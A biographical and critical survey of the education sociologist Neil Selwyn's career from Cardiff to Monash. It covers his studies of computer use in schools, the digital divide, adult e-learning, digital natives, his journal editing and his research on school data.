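# Neil Selwyn's career as a sociologist of education and technology, from Cardiff to Monash

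## Cardiff: doctoral research and early studies of who uses computers

Neil Selwyn is a British-trained social scientist who has studied digital technology in education since the mid-1990s. He is a professor in the Faculty of Education at Monash University in Melbourne. In *Meet Professor Neil Selwyn*, an interview by two visiting students, Bolea and Saleheen, he described his perspective as "interested in everything apart from teaching and learning". He asks who wants a technology in the classroom, who gains from it and who loses.

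Monash University's *Prof Neil Selwyn* lists his earlier British employers, and a short biographical page, *Neil Selwyn*, dates his visiting appointments. His posts run roughly as follows:

- Cardiff University: doctoral research in the mid-1990s
- University of Bristol: junior post from the end of the 1990s
- Cardiff University School of Social Sciences: lecturer by 2003
- Institute of Education, London: before 2012
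- Monash University: since 2012
- Visiting and honorary posts: Gothenburg (2016 to 2017), Oxford (2023 to 2027) and Lund (January to May 2025)

John Furlong, then head of department at Bristol, hired Selwyn and Keri Facer at the end of the 1990s and put them in the same office, as the two recall in *The sociology of education and digital technology* (Selwyn and Facer, 2014). A paper by Selwyn (2000) gives a Bristol address. By 2003 the *Notes on Contributors* of the *Welsh Journal of Education* listed him at Cardiff again, so he probably returned between those two publications.

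### Computers in schools and the sociology of education

Ed-tech, short for educational technology, means digital technology made for, sold to or used in schools, colleges and universities, and the industry behind it. Most academics who wrote about it in the 1990s wanted to know whether computers helped people learn. Sociologists of education, who study how schooling relates to class, power, inequality and the state, mostly ignored computers, although the sociologist Michael Young had urged them in 1984 to study the social character of technology. Selwyn and Facer find the neglect understandable, since each new device looked like a fad and sociologists already had market reforms of schooling and growing inequality to study. But in their view, it let psychologists dominate the study of ed-tech.

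British governments, by contrast, had taken an interest in school computing since about 1980, and they began spending heavily on it after 1997. "Realising the potential of new technology" was a central education theme of the manifesto on which Tony Blair's Labour Party won that year's election. The National Grid for Learning followed, a £1.6 billion programme to bring computers and the internet, usually called information and communications technology (ICT) in British policy, into all areas of schooling. Selwyn wrote papers on both.

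Selwyn assembled official statistics for England going back to 1986 in *Exploring Patterns of Computer Use in Schools* (2003). The average secondary school spent £2,240 on computers in 1986 and £65,900 in 2002, while the average primary school's spending rose from £305 to £13,000. Spending rose steeply even after he adjusted it for inflation. Over the same period, secondary schools went from one computer for every 60 pupils to one for every six.

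The statistics on how people used the computers were much poorer. A department counted as a regular user if its staff used computers twice a week, although an average teacher gives at least 25 lessons a week. Head teachers filled in the forms, and the head of a large secondary school can hardly know how 200 staff use computers. Changes in wording also affected the results. The share of secondary schools reporting "substantial" use in maths fell from 60 per cent in 2001 to 21 per cent in 2002, when the next answer down changed from "little" to "some". (Selwyn writes that maths, English and the sciences had reached about half by 2002, which fits the 2001 figures but not the 2002 ones.) His main inference still holds: even statistics that probably overstated computer use showed whole subjects in which computers were hardly used.

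### The thesis

Selwyn studied politics, sociology and education for his first degree. He told Bolea and Saleheen that education looked like the easiest field in which to find research money and scholarships, and that digital education was then just beginning. He gave a similar account in the Academy of the Social Sciences in Australia's *Featured Fellow*, published after the academy elected him in 2024. When he was pitching for a scholarship, he recalled, computers in education seemed an under-researched topic that "might be fundable and have a bit of relevance for a few years". Both accounts are recollections from decades later, but neither suggests any early enthusiasm for computers themselves.

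The resulting thesis, *The permeation of IT into 16-19 education*, is an unpublished University of Wales PhD from Cardiff. Selwyn's own reference list dates it to 1998, while the biographical page *Neil Selwyn* puts the doctorate in 1997. His citation is the better guide to the thesis's date, though he may have finished the work in 1997 and deposited it in 1998. The interview mentions doing the PhD "in 1995", which more likely refers to an early stage.

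### Why some students left computers alone

Early in this period, in 1997, Selwyn published a questionnaire on attitudes to computers for students aged 16 to 19, an age group that earlier attitude research had largely overlooked. It covers four components of attitude: how useful people think computers are, how they feel about them, how they behave towards them, and how much control they believe they have when using one. Other researchers later used it. *A cross-cultural validation of the Selwyn's Computer Attitude Scale (CAS)* (2010) reports a test on 438 students in Singapore, whose attitudes were positive overall. Some items had to be removed because they overlapped too closely, which suggests that the original wording did not carry over intact to a different country and decade.

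Selwyn also surveyed the attitudes of 983 students in nine schools and colleges in South Wales. The subject a student was taking, the type of qualification, and whether there was a computer at home had the most influence. Gender, which earlier studies had emphasised, had less influence, and he detected no effect of the particular school or college. This is already a sociological kind of result, because it links attitudes to the course and the household more than to the student's temperament.

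A questionnaire of this kind can show who dislikes computers without explaining why they avoid them. For *What's in the box?*, Selwyn (1998) therefore held focus groups with 96 students in British schools and colleges. He wrote that the usual approach blamed a psychological inability in the student to get on with computers. He called this a "discourse of deficiency" and looked beyond it, identifying three main constructs behind the students' rejection of educational computing. He then discussed how educational computing could be rebuilt in light of what they had told him.

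He applied the argument to universities in a Cardiff working paper, *Understanding students' (non)use of information and communications technology in university* (Selwyn, 2003). It reviews four standard explanations of why people do not use ICT: they cannot afford it, they lack the skills or confidence, they are afraid of it, or they refuse it on principle. Selwyn accepts that money and skill matter, but he also asks whether ICT fits the work students have to do. In many courses, using a computer was not required and brought no advantage, so students treated ICT as a formality to complete before the real work began. If he is right, another computer room will make little difference while the essays and examinations stay the same. The paper synthesises other people's evidence, so it makes the explanation plausible but does not show how many students it covers.

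Selwyn was dissatisfied with his field from the start. In 1997 he published a short piece in the *British Journal of Educational Technology* called *The continuing weaknesses of educational computing research*. In an article from the same year, abstracted by EdITLib, he complained that most studies relied on vague definitions of what it means to be able to use a computer.

Selwyn's fullest statement from the Cardiff years is his 2003 editorial *Education, Technology and Society*. He wrote that most research on ICT in education came from a "closed and self-referential" community of former science, maths and technology teachers in teacher training departments. In his account, they published small case studies confirming that a piece of software worked, as if schools existed outside politics and economics. He advised students to look for good work anywhere except the education section of the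 library. The editorial is a polemic that names writers the field ignored but gives no count of articles to support its description of what the field published. Selwyn returned to the complaint with more authority once he was editing a journal in London.

### From access to consequences

Selwyn's best-known argument of the period concerns the digital divide. In its broad sense, the term means inequality in people's access to digital technology, their use of it and what they gain from it. Around 2000, according to van Dijk (2006), it commonly meant only the gap between people who have access to computers and the internet and those who do not. Under that narrower definition, the problem is fairly easy to solve, because a government can buy the missing equipment.

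In *Reconsidering Political and Popular Understandings of the Digital Divide*, Selwyn (2004) traced the idea to the centre-left's social inclusion policies of the 1980s and 1990s, then raised four difficulties with it. First, it is unclear what counts as ICT, since a digital television, a mobile phone and a networked computer do different things for their owners. Second, policymakers tended to use "access" to mean only that equipment was present. Third, they assumed that people who have access will use what they have. Fourth, treating the divide as either-or leaves out the consequences, which are presumably the reason for caring about it.

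Selwyn replaced the single line between haves and have-nots with a series of stages, which the ICT4D Blog (2006) summarises. Formal access means that the technology is available in theory, while effective access means that a person feels able to use it. Engagement means use that has some meaning for the person. Short-term outcomes and wider consequences follow. Money, education, know-how, and friends or relatives who can help all affect who gets from one stage to the next. Selwyn borrowed the sociological terms economic, cultural and social capital for these resources.

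*Exploring Patterns of Computer Use in Schools* illustrates the first step with British towns that were converting public payphones to handle e-mail. Everybody in such a town then had formal access to e-mail, but not the same access as someone with a computer at home. To extend Selwyn's example, suppose an unemployed man walks past one of these payphones every day. He has no e-mail address and does not know how to get one, so his access is only formal. It becomes effective when his niece sets up an account for him and shows him how to use the keypad. He sends her one message to try it out, which counts as use, though it changes little for him. When he starts answering job advertisements from the payphone, he is engaged with it. Whether he gets an interview is an outcome, and whether he ends up in steady work is a consequence. A survey that asked only whether he could get to an e-mail terminal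 would have put him on the connected side of the digital divide from the first day.

The scheme is hard to apply in practice. Counting terminals is easy, but finding out what someone gained from using one takes years, and even then the computer's effect is hard to separate from everything else in that person's life. According to a review hosted by the National Foundation for Educational Research (NFER), the phrase "digital divide" simplifies reality but may be useful for mobilising attention and funding. Like Selwyn, van Dijk looked beyond equipment. He surveyed the research of 2000 to 2005 and sorted it by four kinds of access (motivational, physical, skills and usage). By then, attention was shifting from physical access to skills and usage.

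### Adults learning at home

The largest empirical test of these ideas came from research on adults. Labour's policy on lifelong learning presented ICT as a way to free individual learners and broaden social inclusion, and Selwyn examined that claim in a series of studies with Stephen Gorard, his most frequent co-author in these years. Some were small, including one that drew on interviews with 36 adults learning in ICT settings and found social and economic barriers as well as technical ones. Another, with Louise Madden, used existing survey data on 5,885 adults, of whom 36 per cent reported no learning since leaving school. According to the abstract in EdITLib, access to ICT was associated with age and class. Any raw link between owning a computer and taking a course may therefore simply reflect such differences between people.

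The main project was Adults Learning @ Home, funded by the Economic and Social Research Council, the British public funder of social science. Furlong drafted the proposal and carried out a handful of the case studies himself. Selwyn and Facer, in an article that is partly a tribute to him, call his case studies the richest data of all. The team surveyed 1,001 adults door to door, interviewed 100 people at length, and then spent a year following 25 computer users together with their families and friends.

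TrainingZone's *E-Learning Attracts 'Usual Suspects'* reported that only 8 per cent of the adults surveyed counted as excluded from computers and the internet, yet 48 per cent had not used a computer in the past twelve months. Roughly four in ten therefore had access in principle but did not use it, which illustrates the distinction made in the 2004 paper. Some 44 per cent used a computer at home and 32 per cent at work, against 11 per cent in a public place such as a library. Participation in e-learning varied by sex and social background in the same way as the age at which people had left school. People who learned with a computer were most often learning about the computer itself. Selwyn recalled pensioners who had "learned to turn spreadsheets into pie-charts then never used them".

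The researchers concluded that ICT mainly benefited people who were already learners or would have become learners anyway. The claim about people who would have become learners anyway is harder to support. It rests on the interviews and the year of observation, because a survey taken at one moment cannot show what the same people would have done without a computer. The interviews also revealed little hidden benefit. In *Reflexivity and technology in adult learning*, Selwyn found that only a minority of the 100 interviewees used technology to think about their education in the way sociologists such as Ulrich Beck had suggested modern people approach their lives, constantly reflecting on them and remaking them.

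Selwyn, Gorard and Furlong gave the full account in *Adult Learning in the Digital Age* (Routledge, 2006). In a review, Bullen welcomed the book as a counterweight to enthusiasm but wondered whether anyone should be surprised by it. He wrote that few educators had ever believed that technology alone would turn non-learners into learners, and he thought it a bit naïve to build a study around that assumption. This is a fair remark about teachers but less fair about ministers, whose policies did rely on the assumption.

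Bullen was more interested in the book's suggestion that many adults face a "digital choice" rather than a divide, because they could use a computer but do not care to. This is a reason not to assume that something is wrong with non-users, much as the 1998 focus groups had provided one for students. But it is a little hard to reconcile with the survey, because if background predicts who takes up e-learning, the choices are not spread evenly through the population. A woman who sees no point in a computer after thirty years of jobs that never involved one has made only a partly free choice.

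## London: the Institute of Education and editing Learning, Media and Technology

Selwyn left Cardiff for London between 2003 and early 2009. *Digital natives* (2009), a blogger's note on a talk he gave to librarians that April, describes him as a senior lecturer at the London Knowledge Lab, a multidisciplinary centre within the Institute of Education. Later biographies name University College London (UCL) instead. The one that opens Selwyn and Jandrić (2020), an email conversation, places him at the "UCL Knowledge Lab", which is the same centre. The Institute was a separate college of the University of London until it merged with UCL in 2014, two years after Selwyn moved to Melbourne.

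### Two papers from 2009

In London, Selwyn continued to compare popular stories about computers with what people did with them, as he had in Cardiff. Some educators, for example, hoped that the social networking sites Facebook and MySpace would draw students back into their studies, while others feared that the sites would distract them. For "Faceworking", Selwyn analysed posts about education on the Facebook "walls" of 909 undergraduates at one British university. A wall was the part of a profile where the owner and friends posted messages. He removed names from the posts he quoted and altered course titles where necessary.

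On Facebook, the students discussed classes afterwards, shared facts about teaching and assessment, and asked for or offered sympathy about their work. They also presented themselves as incompetent or uninterested. Selwyn concluded that Facebook did not necessarily strengthen or weaken their engagement with university, but gave them a "backstage" space, out of their lecturers' sight, to work through the strains of being a student. A student who says she has not started tomorrow's essay may be boasting, panicking or looking for company, so the posts are poor evidence of how much anyone studied. The posts alone also cannot show whether the students would have worked harder without Facebook. They are better evidence of how students wanted to appear to each other, which was Selwyn's main interest.

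His other paper that year, *The digital native* (2009), reviewed the claim that people born since 1980 were "digital natives" with an innate confidence in new technology, along with the large body of writing that repeated it. The American technologist Marc Prensky had been making this claim since 2001. He called their elders "digital immigrants", who might learn the language but would always keep an accent. Enthusiasts such as Don Tapscott thought the young were natural collaborators, while critics such as Andrew Keen thought the internet was turning them into narcissists who cut and pasted other people's ideas. They also disagreed about what schools and libraries should do. Prensky wanted children to teach themselves with a teacher's guidance, and Keen wanted adults to restrict what the young did online. Both sides tended to assume that technology affected young people in much the same way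 everywhere.

Selwyn contrasted this with research on what young people did with computers. Studies in Europe and North America found lower use among girls, rural youth and the children of less educated parents. Teenagers mostly played games, sent text messages and looked things up, while younger children wrote, made pictures and played simple games. Many were not good at searching the internet, and some did not want to use technology at school in the way they used it at home. The researcher danah boyd had met American teenagers she called "conscientious objectors", who stayed off social networking sites because of their politics, because their parents worried or because they felt too cool for the sites. Selwyn concluded that young people's use of technology was varied and often "unspectacular", that the case for digital natives rested at best on anecdote and informal observation, and that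 teachers and librarians therefore still had something to teach young people.

He did not explain how he chose the studies, and his criticism of Prensky's evidence is more convincing than his own generalisation that young people mostly consumed content passively. Helsper and Eynon (2010), in *Digital natives: where is the evidence?*, tested the idea more directly with a nationally representative British survey. They found that generation was one predictor of advanced internet use, but experience, breadth of use, gender and education also mattered, sometimes more. These results count against the idea that young people have an inborn gift for technology, though age still had a real effect.

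### From studying users to criticising the field

From about 2010, Selwyn directed more of his criticism at the academics who studied ed-tech. *Looking beyond learning* (2010) called for a "critical" approach, which starts from his long-standing question of who gains and who loses. He wanted researchers to treat a technology as something that people shape and argue over, not as a device with fixed effects, and to describe its use in real classrooms, including the conflicts. A researcher taking this approach to electronic whiteboards, for example, might ask who chose them, which company profited and what the school went without to pay for them, as well as whether test scores rose.

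The following year Selwyn gave the attitude behind this a deliberately unattractive name, pessimism. *In praise of pessimism* (2011) is an editorial for the *British Journal of Educational Technology* on what its subtitle calls the need for negativity. Selwyn rejected fatalism, the belief that technology is bound to do harm, as firmly as he rejected optimism. His pessimist expects nothing in particular from a new device and observes what teachers and students do with it. He cites Antonio Gramsci's prison notebooks and Joshua Dienstag's book on pessimism as a philosophy, so he evidently meant pessimism as a considered position.

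He published two books in the same year. Jandrić associates *Schools and Schooling in the Digital Age: A Critical Analysis* with themes such as class, race and social provision. *Education and Technology: Key Issues and Debates* reached a third edition in 2021. When Jandrić cited Selwyn's 2011 writing as an example of predicting the future of education, Selwyn was amused because he saw his work very differently. He said he tried to stay with the messy present and talked about the future mainly because everyone else in ed-tech did.

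Selwyn complained that academics focused on the "state of the art", meaning what the newest technology might do for learning. They took far less interest in the "state of the actual", meaning what is happening with the technology that schools already have. Research on the first might describe how virtual reality could teach chemistry, while research on the second might find that logging in to laptops takes up half the lesson. He said that when a technology disappointed, people usually responded that the next one would put things right.

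He illustrated his distrust with a story about a funding interview in the 2000s. His team was bidding to a government agency for a project on "learning platforms", the online systems that schools were adopting to manage lessons and pupils' work. The panel asked how the team would deal with negative findings, and the chair then answered: "Only. Good. News. Will. Be. Used." Selwyn told Jandrić that he had found it helpful ever since to treat mainstream academic writing on ed-tech as a form of propaganda.

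One remark, recalled at least ten years later, is weak evidence for that claim. It concerns what an agency meant to do with a report and does not show that academics distorted their results. Selwyn's better argument is about how researchers frame their questions. He pointed out that anyone who sets out to study "Technology Enhanced Learning" has already decided that technology enhances learning. He also acknowledged that most people in the field meant well and wanted to help students or widen participation, which is a little hard to reconcile with the word "propaganda".

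### The charge of hostility to technology

Some readers have taken this as plain dislike of technology. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning, objected to a later paper in which Facer and Selwyn stated that digital technology does not transform education, improve learning or fix inequalities. Downes called these "straw man arguments against technology" and thought the paper came close to suggesting that people abandon ed-tech. He added that the paper badly needed a response, but he had no room to give one.

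Selwyn told Jandrić that people always assume he must be anti-technology because he tries to be critical, but that he is not. He called AI "impressive and fascinating technology" and wanted teachers to have more say in what schools use it for. He said opponents also regularly shouted down another critic, the independent writer Audrey Watters, as someone who did not understand technology.

The straw man charge fails on digital natives, at least, because Selwyn quoted named authors who had made the claims he disputed. It is stronger against a flat statement that technology does not improve learning. Results vary between programs and classrooms, which is why Selwyn asks for research that pays attention to context. Downes acknowledged the paper's concession that earlier technologies were "not worthless". A pessimist may also settle the answer in advance, just as an optimist does. Selwyn's defence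 is that he expects nothing and then looks, but this works only if he is as ready to report a success as a failure.

### Editing the journal

From 2011, Selwyn could act on his criticisms of the field by helping to decide what *Learning, Media and Technology* published. The journal has its roots in media education and in film, television and communications studies. Its *Journal overview* calls for critical work, mainly from the social sciences, humanities and arts, and states that the journal is "not a generic 'Ed Tech' journal". The editors do not want how-to guides for teachers, speculation about what technology might do in future, or context-free studies of one technology in one institution, which Selwyn had been objecting to since Cardiff.

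Cathy Lewin retired as editor at the start of 2011. In five years she had played a large part in merging the journal with *Education, Communication & Information*, raised its output to four issues a year and worked to get it into two major citation indexes. Selwyn and Martin Oliver signed that year's first issue as editors and welcomed Rebecca Eynon of the University of Oxford, who would take on some of Lewin's responsibilities. Oliver stepped down later in 2011, leaving Selwyn and Eynon to edit the journal together.

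Selwyn and Oliver had used that first issue to ask for rich ethnographies, detailed statistical studies, randomised trials and meta-analyses, which pool the results of many earlier studies. Many of the papers they rejected failed mainly on data collection and analysis. They also wanted fewer interchangeable articles built on the same few theories of learning, and more contributors from outside education and social psychology. They said readers could remind them in five years' time how well they had done.

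Selwyn was blunter when he wrote alone. *Ten suggestions for improving academic research in education and technology* (2012) calls ed-tech a "notoriously sloppy area of scholarship" and its researchers a "transient ragbag" from psychology, computer science, sociology and elsewhere. He wrote that many of the brightest, including the education theorist Michael Apple, soon moved on to other subjects. He recommended that researchers have nothing to sell, be certain only of uncertainty, ask what is new about a technology, use theory where it helps, and consider how education and society could be made fairer. As in his 2003 editorial, he made sweeping charges in a short space, but now he was also reading what researchers submitted to a journal. He did not want to solve the problem by turning ed-tech into a discipline. He told Jandrić that for him it was "just a topic", and that people who studied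 it should borrow their ideas from elsewhere.

He and Eynon applied this to the journal through an unwritten mission statement. Selwyn had noticed that many of the best articles he read on education and digital media were not in education journals, so they tried to model *Learning, Media and Technology* on journals such as *New Media & Society*.

Selwyn did most of this editing from Melbourne, after moving to Monash in 2012. In those years he returned to the subject of "Faceworking", which had appeared in a 2009 special issue on what people briefly called "social software", and guest-edited a sequel to that issue. According to Monash University's *Special issue on 'Social Media and Education'*, the sequel contains nine articles by scholars from seven countries, on topics including Facebook groups and teenagers' use of Twitter. He wrote the introduction, *Social media and education … now the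 dust has settled* (2016), with Eve Stirling of Sheffield Hallam University.

In his reading notes on Selwyn and Stirling, *Social media and education… now the dust has settled*, the sociologist Mark Carrigan (2019) reports that they thought social media had become so ordinary since 2009 that the term meant little to people outside universities. Access was still uneven, because many people could reach the platforms only by phone or over a slow connection. Education researchers were still looking for good news and examples of "what works", and hoping for a "killer app" that would change how people learn. Selwyn's opinion of most work on the subject had hardly improved after five years as editor.

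He also published in the journal during these years. Monash University's *Minding our language* summarises an article in which he attacked the field's fondness for words like "game changer", "disruption" and "transformation". He argued that people who use these words rarely consider that a technology may produce no learning at all. He thought changing the vocabulary would be one of the easiest ways to improve the field.

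Selwyn stepped down at the end of 2016 after six years, one more than he had planned. John Potter, who had handled the journal's viewpoints and reviews and had commented on a draft of "Faceworking", joined Eynon as co-editor in 2017. The three reviewed the journal's decade in Selwyn, Potter and Eynon (2017), *A decade of Learning Media and Technology*. Selwyn was pleased that the journal had attracted more early-career researchers, particularly those working on gender, sexuality, race, class and disability, and authors from more countries. He also valued its focus on critical studies and its series on theoretical traditions and key thinkers. He doubted that he and Eynon had fully matched the media journals they admired, and he was frustrated by how slowly publishers were dealing with open access. Eynon added that critical researchers did not yet always think of the journal first.

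In his farewell as editor, Selwyn reported progress on theory and on the range of contributors, but he did not mention the ethnographies, statistical studies or trials that he and Oliver had also asked for in 2011. The journal had acquired a clearer identity, but an editor's farewell is not much evidence that its empirical work had become stronger.

Potter took the "Ten suggestions" as a guide for his own editing. He also compared the fields that the journal covers to the two cities in a China Miéville novel, whose inhabitants share the same streets and learn not to see one another. Later editors kept to critical themes, with special issues on AI and education in 2020 and feminist perspectives in 2022 (Learning, Media and Technology, *Special issues*). Selwyn kept writing for the journal, including articles on AI. He was one of eight past and present editors who wrote *Looking back and looking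 forward* (2025), an editorial on twenty years of critical perspectives. The others were Lewin, Oliver, Eynon, Potter, Ben Williamson, Felicitas Macgilchrist and Luci Pangrazio. The last four were editing the journal in October 2025, according to its Bluesky profile.

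## Monash from 2012: books on ed-tech's promises and studies of school data

In 2012, Selwyn moved to Melbourne to join Monash University's Faculty of Education and its Digital Education Research group, according to Bolea and Saleheen. There he wrote several books disputing the claims that companies, governments and academics make for ed-tech. He also led or joined several funded studies of how Australian schools and universities use the technology they already have.

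### Three books on ed-tech's promises

In *Education in a Digital World* (2013), Selwyn disputed the idea that ed-tech works in much the same way everywhere. He recalled in Selwyn and Jandrić that people were then still captivated by Bill Gates's slogan "content is king" and assumed that local culture, history and politics hardly mattered. He said that seeing Samsung's container classrooms arrive in South African villages "tipped me over the edge". Each was a 40-foot shipping container fitted out as a Western-style classroom for 20 children, with solar-powered notebook computers, webcams and a 50-inch whiteboard.

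The containers illustrate the assumption he disliked, though they don't show whether the children inside learned more or less. His wider case rested on comparisons between countries, including Singapore's national "masterplans" for ICT, the cultural background to robots in Japan, and the differences between Nepal's ICT agenda and Norway's. He also criticised One Laptop Per Child, a scheme to supply cheap laptops to children in poorer countries, as "tone-deaf" to local culture and regional politics. By his own account, the book is among his lowest-selling and least-cited, but he thought the school closures of 2020 supported its argument. Some places quickly dropped the video service Zoom over privacy while others took it up eagerly, and many schools in poorer countries turned to radio, television and paper worksheets.

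Selwyn's next book, *Distrusting Educational Technology* (2014), was more openly political. He treated ed-tech as ideology, arguing that apparently neutral tools had pulled education away from being a public good and towards individualism and the market. In a review for a London School of Economics blog, the technology writer Wendy Grossman reports that he found three ideologies in these tools: libertarian, neoliberal and "new economy". He then examined four kinds of technology. He argued that virtual classrooms tended to reproduce the ordinary classroom and its authoritative teacher, and that games replaced real incentives with points and leaderboards. He also argued that few people had the skill or interest to modify open source software, although anyone may do so, and that most people on social media only watched.

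Grossman thought Selwyn's distrust was fair but had several reservations. She pointed out that people who only watch on one site may contribute on another. She herself was active on Twitter, posted occasionally on Facebook and only watched on YouTube. She also argued that open source software at least offers a choice that commercial software does not. In her view, Selwyn wrote about mainstream pupils and left out those whom mainstream classrooms fail, such as a severely autistic teenager in New York who had completed many courses online. He also only alluded to privacy, she noted, although software can record everything a student does.

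Selwyn soon took up her last point, though not in reply to her. In *Data entry* (2015), he discussed "dataveillance", the monitoring of people through their data. He also noted that most people create data for others to process, largely without realising it, which bears on her point about passive users. On that view, even Grossman's busy Twitter account is passive in one respect. Her other two points are harder to answer. Selwyn told Jandrić that remote schooling in 2020 plainly failed many students with special needs, but an emergency measure imposed on everyone is weak evidence about a teenager who does well online. And although few people rewrite open source software, a school still has that choice if it employs someone who can.

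In the third book, *Is Technology Good for Education?* (2016), Selwyn examined claims that technology makes education more democratic, more personal and more "calculable", meaning easier to measure and track, as well as education's growing commercialisation. The reviewer Alex Snowdon summed up the book's answer as "yes and no – it's complicated". On fairness, Selwyn cited research which found that well-educated people were far more likely to take MOOCs, free online courses open to very large numbers. He also asked what becomes of education as a "social and shared endeavour" when each student follows a separate path, and whose interests measurement and commercialisation served.

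Snowdon, a classroom teacher, thought it self-evident that technology has many good uses in education, and he wondered whether the book would be contrarian or too abstract to help teachers. He found it neither, and his review is almost wholly favourable. But he was a sympathetic reader who wrote for the left-wing site Counterfire and shared Selwyn's commitment to public education and equality.

Selwyn told Bolea and Saleheen that technology often produces a "Matthew effect", in which everybody may improve but those already ahead improve much more. A minister concerned mainly with the weakest pupils could accept these unequal benefits. Selwyn cares about the gap as well. Separately, he argued that a school that spends money on laptops cannot spend it on something else. He said he would have no problem with technology in education if it came without costs or consequences.

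### Inside three high schools

Selwyn went into schools to see what those costs and benefits looked like day to day. The Australian Research Council, the government body that funds university research, supported the work from 2014 to 2016. Selwyn, Nicola Johnson and Scott Bulfin were the investigators, according to Digital Education Research @ Monash's *Making a digital difference*. The three wrote *Everyday Schooling in the Digital Age* (2017) with Selena Nemorin, about why digital technology had changed the basic work of high schools so little.

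The team studied three contrasting Australian high schools, called Mountview, Lakeside and Middleborough in the research. According to Nemorin, three researchers spent 25 months there, made more than 300 visits and observed for about 500 hours. They sat in on lessons and meetings, interviewed people, took photographs, recorded video and sound, and explored the schools' online systems.

One of their subjects was the laptop or tablet that students brought from home. Under Prime Minister Kevin Rudd, the federal government had given small laptops to students from Year 9 up. When this became too expensive, many schools asked parents to buy a device instead. Johnson (2019), in *Schools are asking students to bring digital devices to class*, reported that the devices at one public secondary school usually sat unused. Some were broken or uncharged, and they did not all have the same software. Logging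 in could take ten minutes at busy times. Some students spent much of their time going to and from the library to borrow a machine. Some teachers decided the devices were not worth the trouble and went back to textbooks and worksheets.

Johnson also watched students sit quietly absorbed in their screens while obviously learning nothing. She concluded that whether a device is in use doesn't show whether the teaching is good. This is a reason for caution about statistics like those Selwyn had worked with in 2003, which counted how often school departments used computers.

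Nemorin found in the fieldwork that some students used technology to avoid work, but most used it to get work done, often in ways that no teacher had planned. They recorded lessons for absent friends and shared note-taking in Google Docs. In a Chinese class at Middleborough, where the teacher did not want new technology, students secretly looked things up on their phones. Selwyn was gloomier in *the messy realities of digital schooling*, a talk on the same study. He said that students' alternative uses of technology tended to work against engagement and learning. He also said that schools absorbed innovations such as personalised learning and "maker" projects, in which students design and build things, into their existing restrictive routines.

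These accounts are hard to combine because the researchers were describing different students and classes, and a study of three schools cannot show which pattern is more common in Australia. The study gives better evidence of how small problems grow. At Lakeside, a student emailed his maths teacher on a Friday to say that he had misread an assignment. She never received the email, and on Sunday night she threatened to fail him if he did not hand in the correct work by the end of the evening. He copied in his father, who sent increasingly angry messages and eventually accused her of harassment. The school's Head of Innovation blamed the speed of email, which left nobody time to reflect, but he and the principal also thought the teacher was wrong.

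### What university students found useful

Selwyn studied a similar question in universities, this time with a survey. *What works and why* (Henderson, Selwyn and Aston, 2017) uses answers collected in 2014 from 1,658 undergraduates at two Australian universities. The paper does not name them, but the project page of Digital Education Research @ Monash identifies them as Monash and Griffith. The researchers asked students which examples of technology-based learning in their courses had been most useful, and why. They sorted the 4,594 examples into eleven practices.

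| What the technology was useful for | Students citing it (%) |
|---|---|
| Organising and managing study | 46.9 |
| Working from anywhere | 32.7 |
| Saving time | 30.6 |
| Replaying and revising material, mainly recorded lectures | 27.9 |
| Researching information | 27.9 |
| Basic tasks such as typing notes and essays | 26.4 |
| Communicating and collaborating | 16.8 |
| Adding to university materials, for example with outside videos | 14.6 |
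| Seeing information in different ways | 11.7 |
| Saving money | 4.4 |
| Gauging progress | 4.2 |

The most common answers concerned the logistics of being a student. One student was glad to sleep in for an extra 15 minutes. Another called the recorded lectures the most useful service but admitted using them very rarely. Henderson and colleagues concluded that digital technology was central to undergraduate life but not "transforming" teaching and learning. They thought students chose the uses that suited their courses, so a university that wanted more creative uses would have to change its assignments and assessment. Selwyn had said much the same of British students in his 2003 Cardiff working paper.

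The sample has obvious weaknesses. Every undergraduate could take part, but only about 2 per cent of those enrolled responded. Two-thirds of them were women and three-quarters were at Monash, although the researchers found no notable difference in the answers by sex or university. Students answering an open question may also name what comes to mind first rather than what helped most. The researchers seem a little harsh in doubting that watching lectures again was a particularly advanced form of learning, since a student who goes back over a lecture she did not understand is surely trying to learn.

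The paper opens by describing the potential of technology-enabled learning as "well-proven", but in the later paper to which Downes objected, Selwyn and Keri Facer stated flatly that digital technology does not improve learning. The two positions are compatible only if the first is about what technology can do under good conditions and the second about what it usually does.

### From school data to data literacy

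Selwyn continued to write with Facer, his colleague from Bristol, after he left Britain, and in 2014 they published an account of how sociologists of education had neglected computers. By then, sociologists elsewhere were becoming interested in code and data under the name "digital sociology", and Selwyn later wrote a book about the field, *What Is Digital Sociology?* (2019). He explained in *Data entry* that digital sociologists start from the view that data is political, because somebody decides what to count and how to sort it, and those decisions affect the people counted.

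He wanted education researchers to apply this to datafication, the turning of school life into digital data used to manage students and teachers. At Brookdale High School, for example, parents can report an absence through an app instead of phoning the office, and their entry updates the school's records. Data Smart Schools' *The behind-the-scenes work of producing school data (part 1)* (2020) uses the app to illustrate the unseen work of producing data, some of which parents now do.

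Selwyn, Pangrazio and their colleague Cumbo later distinguished the administrative, analytical and anticipatory aspects of attendance data, according to Data Smart Schools' *new DSS article in Research In Education* (2021). Suppose a boy misses three Mondays in a row. When the office logs each absence and tells his parents, it is using the data for administration. A year coordinator who notices that the absences all fall on Mondays is analysing it. If software then marks him as likely to drop out, the school is using the data to anticipate what he will do, and teachers may start treating him differently before anyone has asked why he is absent.

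The three schools in the earlier study sent parents automatic text messages when a child was late or absent or had missed a homework deadline. Staff considered the messages a boon, but a Year 11 student told Nemorin's team that the system often got it wrong, setting off arguments at home and a flurry of calls and texts during lessons. At the time, Mountview was asking parents in its newsletter not to call or text their children.

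Selwyn first did fieldwork on school data in two Australian secondary schools, with money from the Spencer Foundation, an American funder of education research. In *Exploring the role of digital data in contemporary schools and schooling*, Selwyn, Henderson and Chao (2015) distinguished the data that government agencies demanded from the data that staff collected because they thought it useful. They found compromised knowledge and workarounds, and argued that data mostly reinforced the existing style of school management, partly by leading staff to control themselves. In *There's so Much Data* (2016), another paper from two secondary schools, Selwyn described smaller accountability routines that ran alongside those that state and federal governments imposed.

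A larger project, Data Smart Schools, followed. The Australian Research Council (2018) approved the grant, which was eventually worth A$348,649. The work ran from February 2019 to October 2022, ten months beyond the original end date. Digital Education Research @ Monash's *New ARC funding success!* lists the team as Selwyn, Dragan Gasevic, Michael Henderson and Luci Pangrazio. They planned case studies of schools, followed by design work in which staff and students would help to develop better data tools. Data Smart Schools' *About the project* includes "improved student outcomes" among the promised benefits. This was an unusual aim for Selwyn, who had said he was interested in everything apart from teaching and learning, though the conventions of grant applications probably explain some of the language.

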